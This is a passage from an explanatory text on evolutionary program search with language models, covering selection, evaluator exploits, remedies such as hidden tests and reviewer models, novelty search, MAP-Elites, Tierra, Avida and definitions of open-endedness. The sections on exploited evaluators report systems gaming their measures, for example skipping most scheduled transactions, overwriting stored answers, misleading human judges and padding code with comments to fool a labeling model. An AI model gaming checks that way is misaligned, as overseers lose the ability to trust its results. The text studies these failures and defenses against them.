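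A fixed budget allows either more independent runs or more rounds in each run. More runs make the method more like plain sampling, while more rounds give improvements longer to accumulate. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Evolution or Illusion?* by running each of three evolutionary systems 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 rounds per run.

No single way of dividing a fixed number of proposals into runs was best. In one task, scheduling work for computers that run language models, each system could make about 800 proposals. EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 rounds, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 rounds.

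The ranking of the systems also changed with the number of runs. In a task to find the cheapest way to send data between cloud computing centers, EvoX came last when each system had one run and first when each had forty. Its expected best score rose from 1.19 to 1.82 (in thousandths), while AdaEvolve's rose only from 1.50 to 1.59. A system with erratic results gains more from extra runs because only the best run counts. For example, if each run has a 10 percent chance of a breakthrough, forty runs have about a 98.5 percent chance of producing at least one.

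This weakens many published comparisons, including part of Gideoni's. Because of the cost, Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each problem, and a second run might have changed the count of four and six. However, their simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems, so bad luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Extra runs carry a risk too, since they produced programs that exploited a flaw in one of Oved's evaluators.

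### Where selection and memory help

Jiang, Ding and Zhu (2026), in *DeltaEvolve*, tested selection more directly by removing one part of the loop at a time. They ran three versions of an AlphaEvolve-style system on five tasks. The standard version included the best earlier programs and their scores in the prompt. The second included the best programs but left out the scores. The third included the scores but chose the earlier programs at random.

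| Task | Standard | Scores hidden | Programs chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box optimization | 2.642 | 2.578 | 1.429 |
| Hexagon packing | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.786 |
| Finding formulas for data | 3.265 | 3.179 | 2.576 |
| Solving differential equations | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.803 |
| Efficient convolution | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.550 |

Hiding the scores from the model made little difference, but removing selection lowered the result on every task. The model apparently improves by imitating and extending good programs, and learns little from their scores. A score of 0.95 indicates that a program is good but not why. The evaluator contributes mainly by selecting the programs the model sees.

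This seems to conflict with the success of Gideoni's sequential method, which also chose earlier programs at random. But the two tests used different tasks and models, and the sequential method excluded programs that failed to run. It also drew only on the previous generation, whereas Jiang's random version drew on the whole history, including the weak early programs. A strong model may need a lot of selection only when the problem is hard.

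In chip design, both the language model and the archive mattered. Chen, Karri and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoP&R*, evolved the formula that a program minimizes when it decides where to put components on a chip. They then removed parts of their system and compared an overall score on four designs:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Random changes without a language model | 1.24 |
| Language model without repeated rounds | 2.14 |
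| Archive of only the best candidate and its scores | 2.42 |
| Archive of several top candidates and their scores | 3.14 |
| Archive of varied candidates and their measurements | 3.68 |
| Full system | 4.87 |

Besides scores, the full system's archive recorded failed attempts, why they failed, and how each part of a formula behaved during placement. The version without repeated rounds used only half as much processor time as the full system, so comparing the two is not quite fair. But the versions with weaker archives used about as much time as the full system and still scored lower, so the fuller archive helped here.

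Repeated rounds also helped in machine learning competitions, even in Gideoni's experiments. Plain sampling matched or beat AIDE, a specialized system, in only two of ten competitions, while the sequential method did so in six. Building a good predictor usually requires trying something, seeing what went wrong and fixing it.

*AdaEvolve* reports the largest gains from search, on 172 open-ended programming problems. One call to GPT-5 averaged 20.6 points, and AdaEvolve averaged 61.3 using the same model. But AdaEvolve made 50 calls, and the comparison does not include the best of 50 independent answers. Other evolutionary systems are a fairer comparison because they also had 50 calls, and they averaged between 43.0 and 50.8.

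When progress stalls in AdaEvolve, a language model reviews the problem and the recent failures and proposes a new strategy. This step helped more than any other component, including selection and the archive. Without it, the average score on circle packing fell from 2.629 to 2.521. In one run, the search had been stuck for eight rounds when the model suggested a standard numerical optimization method, and the next round produced a clear improvement.

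A language model's suggestions can also limit a search. Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, evolved the layouts of image-recognition networks. When a language model alone chose the changes, the best network reached 33.5 percent accuracy after brief training. When an algorithm forced variety by choosing the kind and location of each change, and the model only filled in the details, accuracy rose to 36.2 percent. Adding an option to repeat kinds of change that had worked before raised it to 38.9 percent, and favoring the kinds that had succeeded most often raised it to 40.8 percent. The model had only 8 billion weights, and a stronger one might plan better, but the result is consistent with the worry that language models keep returning to familiar designs.

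*CodeEvolve* (2025) also suggests that the design of the loop matters. Its system beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems with equal budgets, and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine.

### Proofs from single prompts

An unreleased OpenAI model has produced new mathematics, for most problems without an evolutionary loop around it. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by the model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9 percent of them.

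OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts over a sign error the day after releasing them, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026). About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026).

These results differ in kind from most of AlphaEvolve's, which improve a number, such as a sum of radii, so the evaluator can score small improvements. A proof has no such natural score, because even if nine steps out of ten are correct, the last may be easy or impossible. A checker that only accepts or rejects the whole proof gives no credit for the nine. This is the needle-in-a-haystack problem again, and an evolutionary loop has little to guide its search unless someone finds a way to score partial proofs.

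*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists other results of this kind. Astra, an internal OpenAI model, settled or advanced ten long-standing questions, including the well-known algebra problem of whether non-sofic groups exist.

Given a single prompt, a reasoning model can write a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, trying several approaches and dropping those that fail. Developers also commonly train such models by reinforcement learning on scored answers. Some trial and selection may therefore happen during the model's reasoning and some during its training, but no engineer had to build an archive or write an evaluator for each problem.

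Exceeding human results therefore does not require an explicit evolutionary loop. The loop's value depends on how much the model can do in one attempt. Suppose a result requires three separate improvements, and the model finds each with probability 1/10. If attempts are independent, one of them must find all three improvements at once, which takes 1,000 tries on average. A loop that keeps each improvement needs only about 30. The loop matters little if a stronger model finds each improvement half the time, because independent attempts then need 8 tries on average and the loop needs 6.

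The same arithmetic may explain why simple sampling can do well on problems that once seemed to need evolution. It also suggests that the loop will remain useful on problems at the edge of a model's ability, as long as an evaluator can recognize each partial success.

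## Selection follows the measure, not the designer's intention

An evaluator can also give credit to a candidate that has made no progress. An evolutionary loop copies candidates based only on their scores, so it keeps any change that raises the score, whether or not the change helps with the intended task.

Suppose nine programs do a job as intended and score between 50 and 60, with better work earning more. A tenth program does nothing useful, but it triggers a bug in the evaluator and scores 1,000. If the loop copies only the top scorer, the whole next generation descends from that program. The measure ranked the other nine correctly, so a designer who had tested it only on programs like those would have found no fault. A longer search tests more candidates, so it is more likely to hit such a bug.

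Wiener warned about this gap when he compared machines to wish-granting magic. People had better be sure, he wrote, that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it." He cited W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation from the factory where machinery has just killed his son. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity that bankrupts its owner by making more bottles than it can sell, and a machine trained on war games that wins on points while sacrificing national survival.

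Wiener's worry about speed matters less in most evolutionary experiments, because the designer can look at the winning candidate, discard it and change the measure. If someone notices that the candidate exploited the measure, only time and computing power are lost.

### Exploits and inventions in digital evolution

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. In these four, the score rose but the task remained undone:

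| Intended task | Measure | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Moving across land | Average speed over ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over |
| Jumping | Greatest height of the creature's center of gravity | Tall towers that stood still |
| Repairing a faulty sorting program | Whether the numbers in the output were in order | A program that always returned an empty list |
| Bringing a landing aircraft to a smooth stop | Low forces on the aircraft, cable and pilot | Braking forces so large that the simulator recorded them as zero |

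The aircraft simulator had a bug that turned any number too large to store into zero. Robert Feldt, who ran the experiment, became suspicious because nearly perfect solutions to a hard problem appeared almost at once.

Some of these measures were easy to repair. Karl Sims, who evolved the falling creatures, let each one settle before scoring began, so that its initial height no longer helped its score. The jumping experiment was harder to fix. The new measure was how far the creature's lowest block rose from the ground, and some scores improved nearly tenfold. The creatures with these scores had a heavy head on a long pole. Instead of jumping, they tipped over head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air.

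In a study of self-copying programs, Charles Ofria needed several attempts to stop the programs from evolving faster replication. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent, but replication rates rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

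Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. A program that did so half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test and could still replicate faster afterward. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any program that replicated faster than its ancestors.

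The same kind of search also produced results that researchers welcomed. In one experiment, digital organisms had to follow a trail of nutrients but could not sense where it ended. The researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too many and fall slightly short of a perfect score. One organism evolved a step counter, stopped exactly at the end, and scored perfectly.

In another experiment, a simulated robot arm had to reach targets, but its main motor was disabled without the researchers' knowledge. The arm slowly turned its elbow away from the target and whipped it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot. This solution reached the targets and also exposed a bug in the simulator.

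The search does not distinguish inventions from exploits. The step counter and the empty list both got perfect scores in ways that nobody had foreseen, and only a person who knew the task's purpose could tell which one was useful. Babak Hodjat's team suspected an error when a system solved a signal-routing problem with what seemed to be too few rules. They tested the solution on every possible case, and it was correct. It relied on the order in which the software applied the rules.

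Whether a behavior counts as an invention or an exploit depends on what the designer wanted. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to have many ways of walking, in case some of its legs broke. They searched for the fastest gait for each combination of foot contact, including none, though they thought walking without foot contact was impossible. The search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This suited a project about damaged robots, but a designer who wanted an ordinary walk would have considered it an exploit.

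These anecdotes do not show how often evolution exploits its measures. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories on the field's mailing lists and chose the best from 90 submissions. They think the field's most common surprise is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they did select for, but they give no count and leave a survey of practitioners to future work.

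### Exploited evaluators in language-model systems

A loop built around a language model still selects by score, so it can favor such solutions even though the model was trained on human writing that contains plenty of information about what a sorting program or a timetable is for.

Oved and colleagues found a clear case of this in their comparison of evolutionary systems. One task was to order database transactions so that they all finish as early as possible. The evaluator ran each program on three workloads of 100 transactions and scored it as a million divided by one plus the total finishing time. It checked that no transaction appeared twice in the program's schedule, but not that every transaction appeared.

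AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result. It scheduled one transaction in each workload and skipped the other 99. OpenEvolve's best program scored 4,973 by dropping about 45 transactions from one workload. EvoX's best program scheduled all 300 transactions and scored lowest, at 4,386.

Two of AdaEvolve's forty runs produced the one-transaction schedule. A researcher who had done only three of those runs would have had about a 15 percent chance of seeing it. The smaller exploit is more worrying in practice, because a score of 4,973 looks like ordinary progress.

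Some exploits are simple. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, evolved rules for choosing which stored data a language model should keep, to reduce the memory it uses when reading a long text. One mutation deleted the short piece of code that limited the selection, so the program kept everything and scored well. In *Let the Barbarians In*, a 2025 guide to evolving systems software, a program for balancing work among a language model's specialized parts, called experts, achieved a good balance by giving 97 percent of them zero weight.

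Other exploits interfere with the evaluator itself. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Alexander Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, reports that the system found where the computer's memory held the correct answer and changed it to one that was easier to match. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a mathematician using AlphaEvolve reports that a program created a new kind of list and redefined its length. AlphaEvolve cannot edit its evaluation function, but the function relied on the list's length. The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code, also saw an agent satisfy a check without doing the task.

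Random mutation could produce this kind of interference too. In one of Lehman's anecdotes, an evolving program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to that program and all its rivals. Dharna and colleagues argue that modern models make exploits more powerful. This is plausible because a language model can write working code that deals with files, memory and software libraries. But their evidence is 26 more anecdotes, which cannot establish that exploits have become more frequent.

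### What the remedies miss

The most direct remedy is a stricter check. Poudel and colleagues now require an exact number of selected items for some kinds of rule and set limits on the selection for others. Their evaluator rejects a program that breaks these requirements instead of giving it a low score. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes a similar defense in a system that evolves faster ways to train a small language model. The evaluator restores the official data and error measure before scoring an evolved program, whatever the program has changed.

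Stricter checks stop exploits that somebody has seen or imagined, but they may not stop others. In another of Lehman's anecdotes, William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they then ended the collaboration.

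Designers can also limit what a program may change. *Let the Barbarians In* reports that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the language model could rewrite a whole file than when it could make only small edits. But a narrower search may also miss good solutions that require larger changes.

*Hidden tests* use cases the search has never been scored on. They are good at catching a program that has memorized the answers to the visible tests, but they do not help if they miss the same faults as the visible tests. The program that returns an empty list would pass any number of new tests that check only whether the output is in order, and the one-transaction scheduler would pass with any new workload. *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming problems designed to make cheating possible, combines hidden tests with other ways of detecting cheating.

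Hidden tests can also lose their value through use. If a designer runs a hundred searches and keeps the result that scores best on the hidden tests, those tests have become part of the measure.

Using several measures makes some exploits harder, because a candidate must do well on all of them. Peter Bentley evolved usable tables by rewarding a flat top, stability under a load and low weight. But the result depends on how the designer combines the measures. Suppose the scheduling evaluator added 100 points for each percent of the workload completed. The complete schedule would score 4,386 + 10,000 = 14,386, and the one-transaction schedule 21,277 + 100 = 21,377, so selection would still favor the exploit. Rejecting every incomplete schedule would prevent this, but someone would first have to realize that the evaluator should measure completeness.

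Human reviewers can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for. In one of Lehman's anecdotes, a geologist rejected high-scoring underground maps because they showed chaotic piles of rock that no one with experience would accept. But people can review only a small share of the candidates. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, one AlphaEvolve experiment can produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. AlphaEvolve's users mostly looked at scores, pictures and the mathematical objects the programs constructed.

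Human reviewers can also be fooled. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people judged from video clips whether a robot hand was grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. No one had taught it to deceive, but the measure was the judges' approval, and this position earned it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

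Another language model can review the code faster. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a second agent reads the code of every candidate that passes the evaluator. The system bars suspected exploits from becoming parents, which keeps the descendants of one candidate with an inflated score from taking over the population.

But the reviewing model becomes part of the evaluator. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one model wrote programming puzzles and another labeled the skills each puzzle required. The puzzle-writing model began adding comments that listed impressive skills, and the labeler copied the lists even when the code was simple and unrelated. The researchers solved this by showing the labeler only the code.

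Even a reviewer that catches almost every exploit may miss one in a long search. Suppose 100 of the candidates that pass the evaluator are exploits, and the reviewer catches each with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, and the loop will copy it if it has the highest score.

The remedies work better together, because one may catch an exploit that another misses. They still left much work for the 11 mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. Before each search, an automated critic looked for known kinds of exploit and caught many common ones, but exploits still often emerged during the searches. One user said that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

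### Would a complete specification solve the problem?

A skeptic could call all these cases ordinary mistakes. The scheduling evaluator needed one more test, and the sorting evaluator should have checked that the output contained the original numbers. If designers fully specified what they wanted, a high score would always mean success.

People sometimes use evolution even when they can specify the goal completely. For example, a designer may want a correct method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices that uses fewer multiplications. A computer can check exactly whether a method is correct and count its multiplications, so the goal is fully specified. Evolution is still useful because nobody knows the best method.

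For many practical tasks, however, no complete specification exists. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that met every formal requirement and performed twice as well as two designs that earlier work had identified as probably optimal. One of its lenses was more than 20 meters thick, which the experts had not thought to rule out.

Such an omission can be expensive when the system controls real equipment. Dharna and colleagues describe a neural network that learned by trial and error to control the plasma in a fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. Engineers knew not to do this, but nobody had included the rule in the measure. The physicists asked the team not to use that controller again, and the team trained a new one that could not use those coils.

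Designers may also not know exactly what they want until they see some results. Most of the mathematicians using AlphaEvolve began with a brief description and expected to refine it. A complete specification would have required them to foresee what their experiments would teach them.

Even a complete specification may be a poor guide for a search. In the computer game NetHack, the goal is to bring an amulet back from the bottom of a dungeon. A program can easily detect success, but success is so rare that rewarding it alone gives the search almost no guidance. Developers therefore commonly train on the game's score, which gives points for smaller achievements. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters repeatedly.

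One AlphaEvolve user faced the same choice while looking for a small set of hyperplanes, or flat surfaces in a space of many dimensions, that together cut every edge of a shape. Giving credit only for complete solutions left the search with too little guidance. Giving credit for cutting most of the edges would help, but the user warned that a set that cuts 99 percent of them might be very different from one that cuts them all. The AlphaEvolve team suggested giving partial credit with a large penalty for each missed edge.

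Designers can reduce the conflict by using one measure to guide the search and a stricter test to decide whether to accept the result. An exploit can still waste the search by filling the population with its descendants, but it will fail the final test. This approach works only if designers can state what counts as success. Otherwise they must keep examining results and revising the measure, or drop the fixed measure and select for something else, such as novelty.

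## Growth without a fixed goal

A fixed measure can also hold a search back when no candidate exploits it. A woven finger trap is a tube that grips a finger at each end and tightens when the fingers pull apart. To escape, you first push your fingers together. A search that scored each movement by how far apart the fingers got would reject that push, because it lowers the score. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use the trap to illustrate *deception*, in which following the score leads a search away from the goal.

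The designs that lead to a hard goal often do not resemble it. Early electronic computers used vacuum tubes, which were developed for radio. Anyone selecting devices in 1910 for their ability to calculate would have kept mechanical adding machines and discarded the tubes. Designers can reward each intermediate step if they know what the steps are, but for an ambitious goal they usually don't know. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful its score is as a guide.

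### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, *novelty search*, rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. For example, if the goal is a two-legged robot that walks, the first candidates all fall over. Scoring them by distance favors those that fall farthest, but falling far may be a poor start for walking. Novelty search rewards any new way of falling. Once the search has found the easy ways to fall, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

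The method changes only the scoring step of an ordinary evolutionary algorithm:

1. The designer decides how to describe a candidate's behavior, for example by the place where a robot ends up.
2. The program runs each candidate and finds the k most similar behaviors in the current population and in an archive of past ones. The candidate's novelty is its average distance from them.
3. Candidates whose novelty exceeds a threshold go into the archive.
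4. The most novel candidates become parents.

Suppose earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 meters along a corridor, and k is 2. A robot that stops at 2.5 meters is 0.5 meters from each of its two nearest neighbors, so its novelty is 0.5. One that stops at 8 meters is 5 and 6 meters from its nearest neighbors, so its novelty is 5.5. The goal doesn't affect either score and only determines when the program stops.

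Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a simulated robot in two mazes. The robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal, and an evolved neural network steered it. They compared novelty search with two other selection rules, one that rewarded ending close to the goal and one that selected at random. The harder maze had dead ends near the goal, so the robot had to move away from the goal before reaching it. The table gives the number of runs that produced a successful robot.

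| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than selecting at random. In the medium maze, novelty search and rewarding closeness both always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and rewarding closeness about 56,000.

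The last row shows a limit of novelty search. In the closed maze, the walls kept the number of possible behaviors small. With the outer walls gone, robots could wander into empty space, where every new stopping place counted as novel but reaching it required no skill at getting through a maze.

Novelty search also depends on how the designer describes behavior. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Two robots in opposite corners can be equally far from the goal, so the search treated them as the same and lost useful intermediate steps. But recording 200 positions along each robot's path worked about as well as recording only the last one. The designer therefore doesn't need to know the route, but still has to decide which differences in behavior count as novel.

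### Archives that keep many kinds of solution

Novelty search ignores how well a candidate performs. *Quality-diversity* algorithms look for candidates that differ from one another and are also good of their kind. The best known is MAP-Elites, whose ideas AlphaEvolve borrowed for its archive. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the steps:

1. The user chooses a performance measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges produces a grid of cells.
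2. The program generates random candidates, measures them and puts each in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in one cell, only the best stays.
3. It picks a filled cell at random and makes an altered copy of the occupant.
4. It measures the copy's features and performance.
5. The copy enters the cell that matches its own features if that cell is empty or has a worse occupant. Otherwise the program discards it.
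6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 until time runs out.

Suppose the best short robot moves at 2 meters per second, and a mutation produces a tall one that moves at 0.5. A search that kept only the fastest robots would drop the tall one. MAP-Elites keeps it if no other tall robot found so far is faster, and its tall descendants can improve without competing with short robots. One of their descendants may be short and move faster than the original short robot.

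Mouret and Clune saw such detours when they evolved small neural networks to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel retina. Their grid sorted the networks by connection cost and modularity. Most of the best networks had parents from nearby cells, but the lineages of the four they traced ran through many regions of the grid. The best network MAP-Elites found also outperformed the best one from an algorithm that selected for performance alone. Mouret and Clune called these results preliminary, and selecting for performance alone was already known to mislead the search on this task.

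Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) acknowledge in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that the method needs many trials. The grid also grows quickly with the number of features. With ten ranges per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. Because the user fixes the grid in advance, the results cannot improve further once every cell holds the best possible candidate.

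### Tierra

Some researchers have tried removing the designer's measure altogether. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for memory and processor time. The programs are not scored, so their fitness is the number of descendants they leave, as in biology.

Ray started with one program of 80 instructions. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest descendant had 22 and reproduced almost six times as fast. Some large programs also appeared, including one with more than 23,000 instructions, but they soon died out.

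Parasites also evolved. A parasite has no complete copying routine of its own and runs a neighbor's instead, so it is shorter and quicker to copy. As parasites multiply, hosts decline and many parasites can no longer find a host, which limits their spread. Hosts then evolved immunity, and some parasites evolved ways around it.

Some hosts went further and became hyper-parasites, which exploit parasites in turn. A processor in Tierra uses two registers, or small stores of memory, to hold the location and length of the program it is copying. Ray (1995) explains that when a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returns control to the parasite and overwrites both registers with the hyper-parasite's own location and length. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

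Ray had planned none of this and told the Messenger that "innovation was the surprising thing." But Tierra's runs eventually stopped producing new kinds of program, and Lehman and Stanley report the same problem in similar systems. Russell Standish measured the information in Tierra's programs and found no growth in complexity. Short programs copy faster, so selection for speed often favored simplicity.

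### Avida and the value of intermediate rewards

In *Digital Evolution*, the physicist Christoph Adami says Tierra showed that computer programs can evolve and that his own work would not have existed without it. He developed Avida to run controlled experiments like those biologists do with bacteria. Its programs copy themselves, as Tierra's do, but they can earn extra processor time by performing logical functions on strings of bits.

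In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to study EQU, the hardest of nine such functions. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only logical instruction available was NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise, and EQU takes at least five NAND operations. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19 instructions. With 26 instructions to choose from, a random sequence of that length would match the program about once in 8 × 10^26 tries.

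The simplest functions doubled the rate at which a program received processor time, and EQU multiplied it by 32. Under these rewards, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. Lenski and colleagues then removed the reward for one or two of the simpler functions at a time, in all 36 possible ways, and 124 of 360 populations still evolved it. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it. Evolving EQU therefore required rewards for some simpler functions, but not for any particular one.

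The path to EQU also included harmful mutations. In one population the researchers studied closely, 111 mutational steps led from the ancestor to the first program that performed EQU. Of these, 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The second-to-last step destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed that mutation in the final program, it could no longer perform EQU. In 3 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the function depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier.

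This supports Lehman and Stanley's point that progress may require a drop in the score. It also shows that a fixed set of rewards can work well if designers know which simpler skills are useful. But Lenski and colleagues had set an upper limit, because a program that performed all nine rewarded functions had no further function to gain from.

A team that included Lenski and Ofria later added parasites to Avida. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, a parasite infects a host by performing one of the same logical functions and takes part of its processor time. A new function can then benefit a host partly because the parasites lack it, though they can evolve it too. This rivalry drove the evolution of complex traits, but the experiment still had only nine functions, so hosts could not keep evolving new ones indefinitely.

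### Defining open-endedness

Researchers call a process *open-ended* if it keeps producing new things without settling into a final state. The difficulty is in saying what counts as new. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts, such as designs or programs, and tries to predict the later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

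- *Novelty.* For every t and every T > t, there is a later artifact T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict.
- *Learnability.* For every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the sequence always makes a given later artifact easier to predict.

Here E means the average over any randomness in the system.

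Hughes and colleagues test the definition on a television that shows only static. The observer soon learns how often each brightness occurs, and after that every frame is as hard to predict as the last, so the static is not novel. If someone keeps switching the set to unrelated random channels, the observer may keep seeing new patterns, but the old channels do not help predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

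However, a different source of noise meets the literal definition of open-endedness. A machine tosses a coin repeatedly, adds 1 for heads, subtracts 1 for tails and displays the running total. The best prediction of any later total is the current one, and the average squared error equals the number of tosses in between. After 10 tosses, the error is 10 for toss 20 and 100 for toss 110, so the totals are novel. By toss 19, the error for toss 20 has fallen to 1, so the totals are also learnable.

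Hughes and colleagues let the observer choose how to measure error, and they treat that choice as expressing what the observer finds interesting. They could reasonably reply that nobody cares about the total, but then the two conditions do not separate creativity from drift on their own, and the distinction depends heavily on the observer's interests.

If a chess program's play never changes, a patient observer can eventually learn its habits. If it improves by playing against itself, its successive versions can be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues argue this for AlphaGo, which learned Go partly in this way. It chose moves that experts thought improbable, people who studied those moves got better at beating it, and further training produced play that beat those people again. But chess has a finite number of positions, and no program can improve on perfect play. Hughes and colleagues call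 such a system *finitely* open-ended, meaning it meets the conditions for open-endedness up to some time limit.

Biological evolution largely meets both conditions. A naturalist who knew only the animals of 500 million years ago could not have predicted bats. More fossils make later species easier to predict, because each species is a modified version of an earlier one. It is harder to say whether evolution meets the conditions exactly. Learnability requires every additional observation to improve predictions of every later species, and a mass extinction might make some earlier observations misleading. No finite fossil record can establish that novelty will continue forever.

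### Definitions based on complexity

Older definitions often require growing complexity instead, which has the advantage of needing no observer. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) begins with a simple version, in which a system is open-ended if, for every state it reaches, it later reaches a more complex one. A common measure of an object's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

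A program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on is open-ended by this standard. There are only finitely many programs of any given length, so the count must eventually reach numbers that only longer programs can produce. Under the definition by Hughes and colleagues, the program is not open-ended, because an observer who has learned to count can predict every number.

Complexity can also grow without selection favoring it. If the complexity of each line of descent rises or falls at random but cannot drop below the minimum for a living cell, the most complex line will tend to become more complex over time, because there is more room above than below. Several biologists, including Stephen Jay Gould, have explained the history of life this way. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, also concludes that the growth of complexity in evolution is such a passive trend. This idea was one of Lehman and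 Stanley's reasons for trying novelty search. If selection often removes the unusual forms from which complexity could grow, rewarding those forms directly might speed up the process.

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, *strong* open-ended evolution, in which complexity must rise without limit and must not fall back much. They also use measures that assign low complexity to random strings. One such measure, sophistication, splits an object's description into a program that captures its structure and an input that captures the random remainder, and counts only the program.

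### Evolving the problems together with the solvers

Tierra and Avida ran in worlds with fixed rules. POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, changes the world as well. It pairs each simulated walker with its own terrain. While each walker trains on its terrain, POET makes small random changes to the terrains to find challenging new ones. It occasionally moves walkers to other terrains.

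The transfers matter because a skill developed on one terrain may be needed on another. According to Hughes and colleagues, POET's walkers eventually crossed terrains that walkers trained directly on them could not. In their terms, the changes to the terrains supply novelty, and because each change is small, a terrain can be predicted well from its ancestors. But they expect POET to stop once its walkers can cross every terrain it can represent.

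AdA, a larger system, is a single agent that trains on games in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks. A program keeps choosing tasks from which the agent can learn. Novelty began to level off after about a month of training, according to Hughes and colleagues, which is sooner than the system's size might suggest. Enlarging either the network or the set of tasks increased the range of worlds the agent could handle, so both had limited it.

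Adding more tasks does not help if most of them are dull. A system that uses a simple distance measure to reward novelty might produce a thousand games that differ only in the color of a ball, much as the robots in the open maze kept finding new empty places to stand. Hughes and colleagues suggest using a language model to judge what people would find novel and interesting, since it was trained on so much human writing.

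*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the main recent approaches to open-endedness and cites OMNI-EPIC (Maxence Faldor and colleagues, 2025) as one example. In OMNI-EPIC, a language model proposes a task and writes the code for a simulated world to attempt it in. A language model then compares the task with similar ones in an archive and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting. An agent trains on the remaining tasks, and the results influence what the system proposes next.

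A language model used as a judge can recognize that changing a ball from blue to red doesn't make a new game, which would be hard to express as a formula. But it may reject something valuable because nothing like it appears in human writing. It may also overrate tasks, because the model writing them can learn to add whatever raises their ratings, as the puzzle-writing model did when it added lists of skills to its code. A language model that never changes is also a fixed measure, though a far broader one than distance from a goal.

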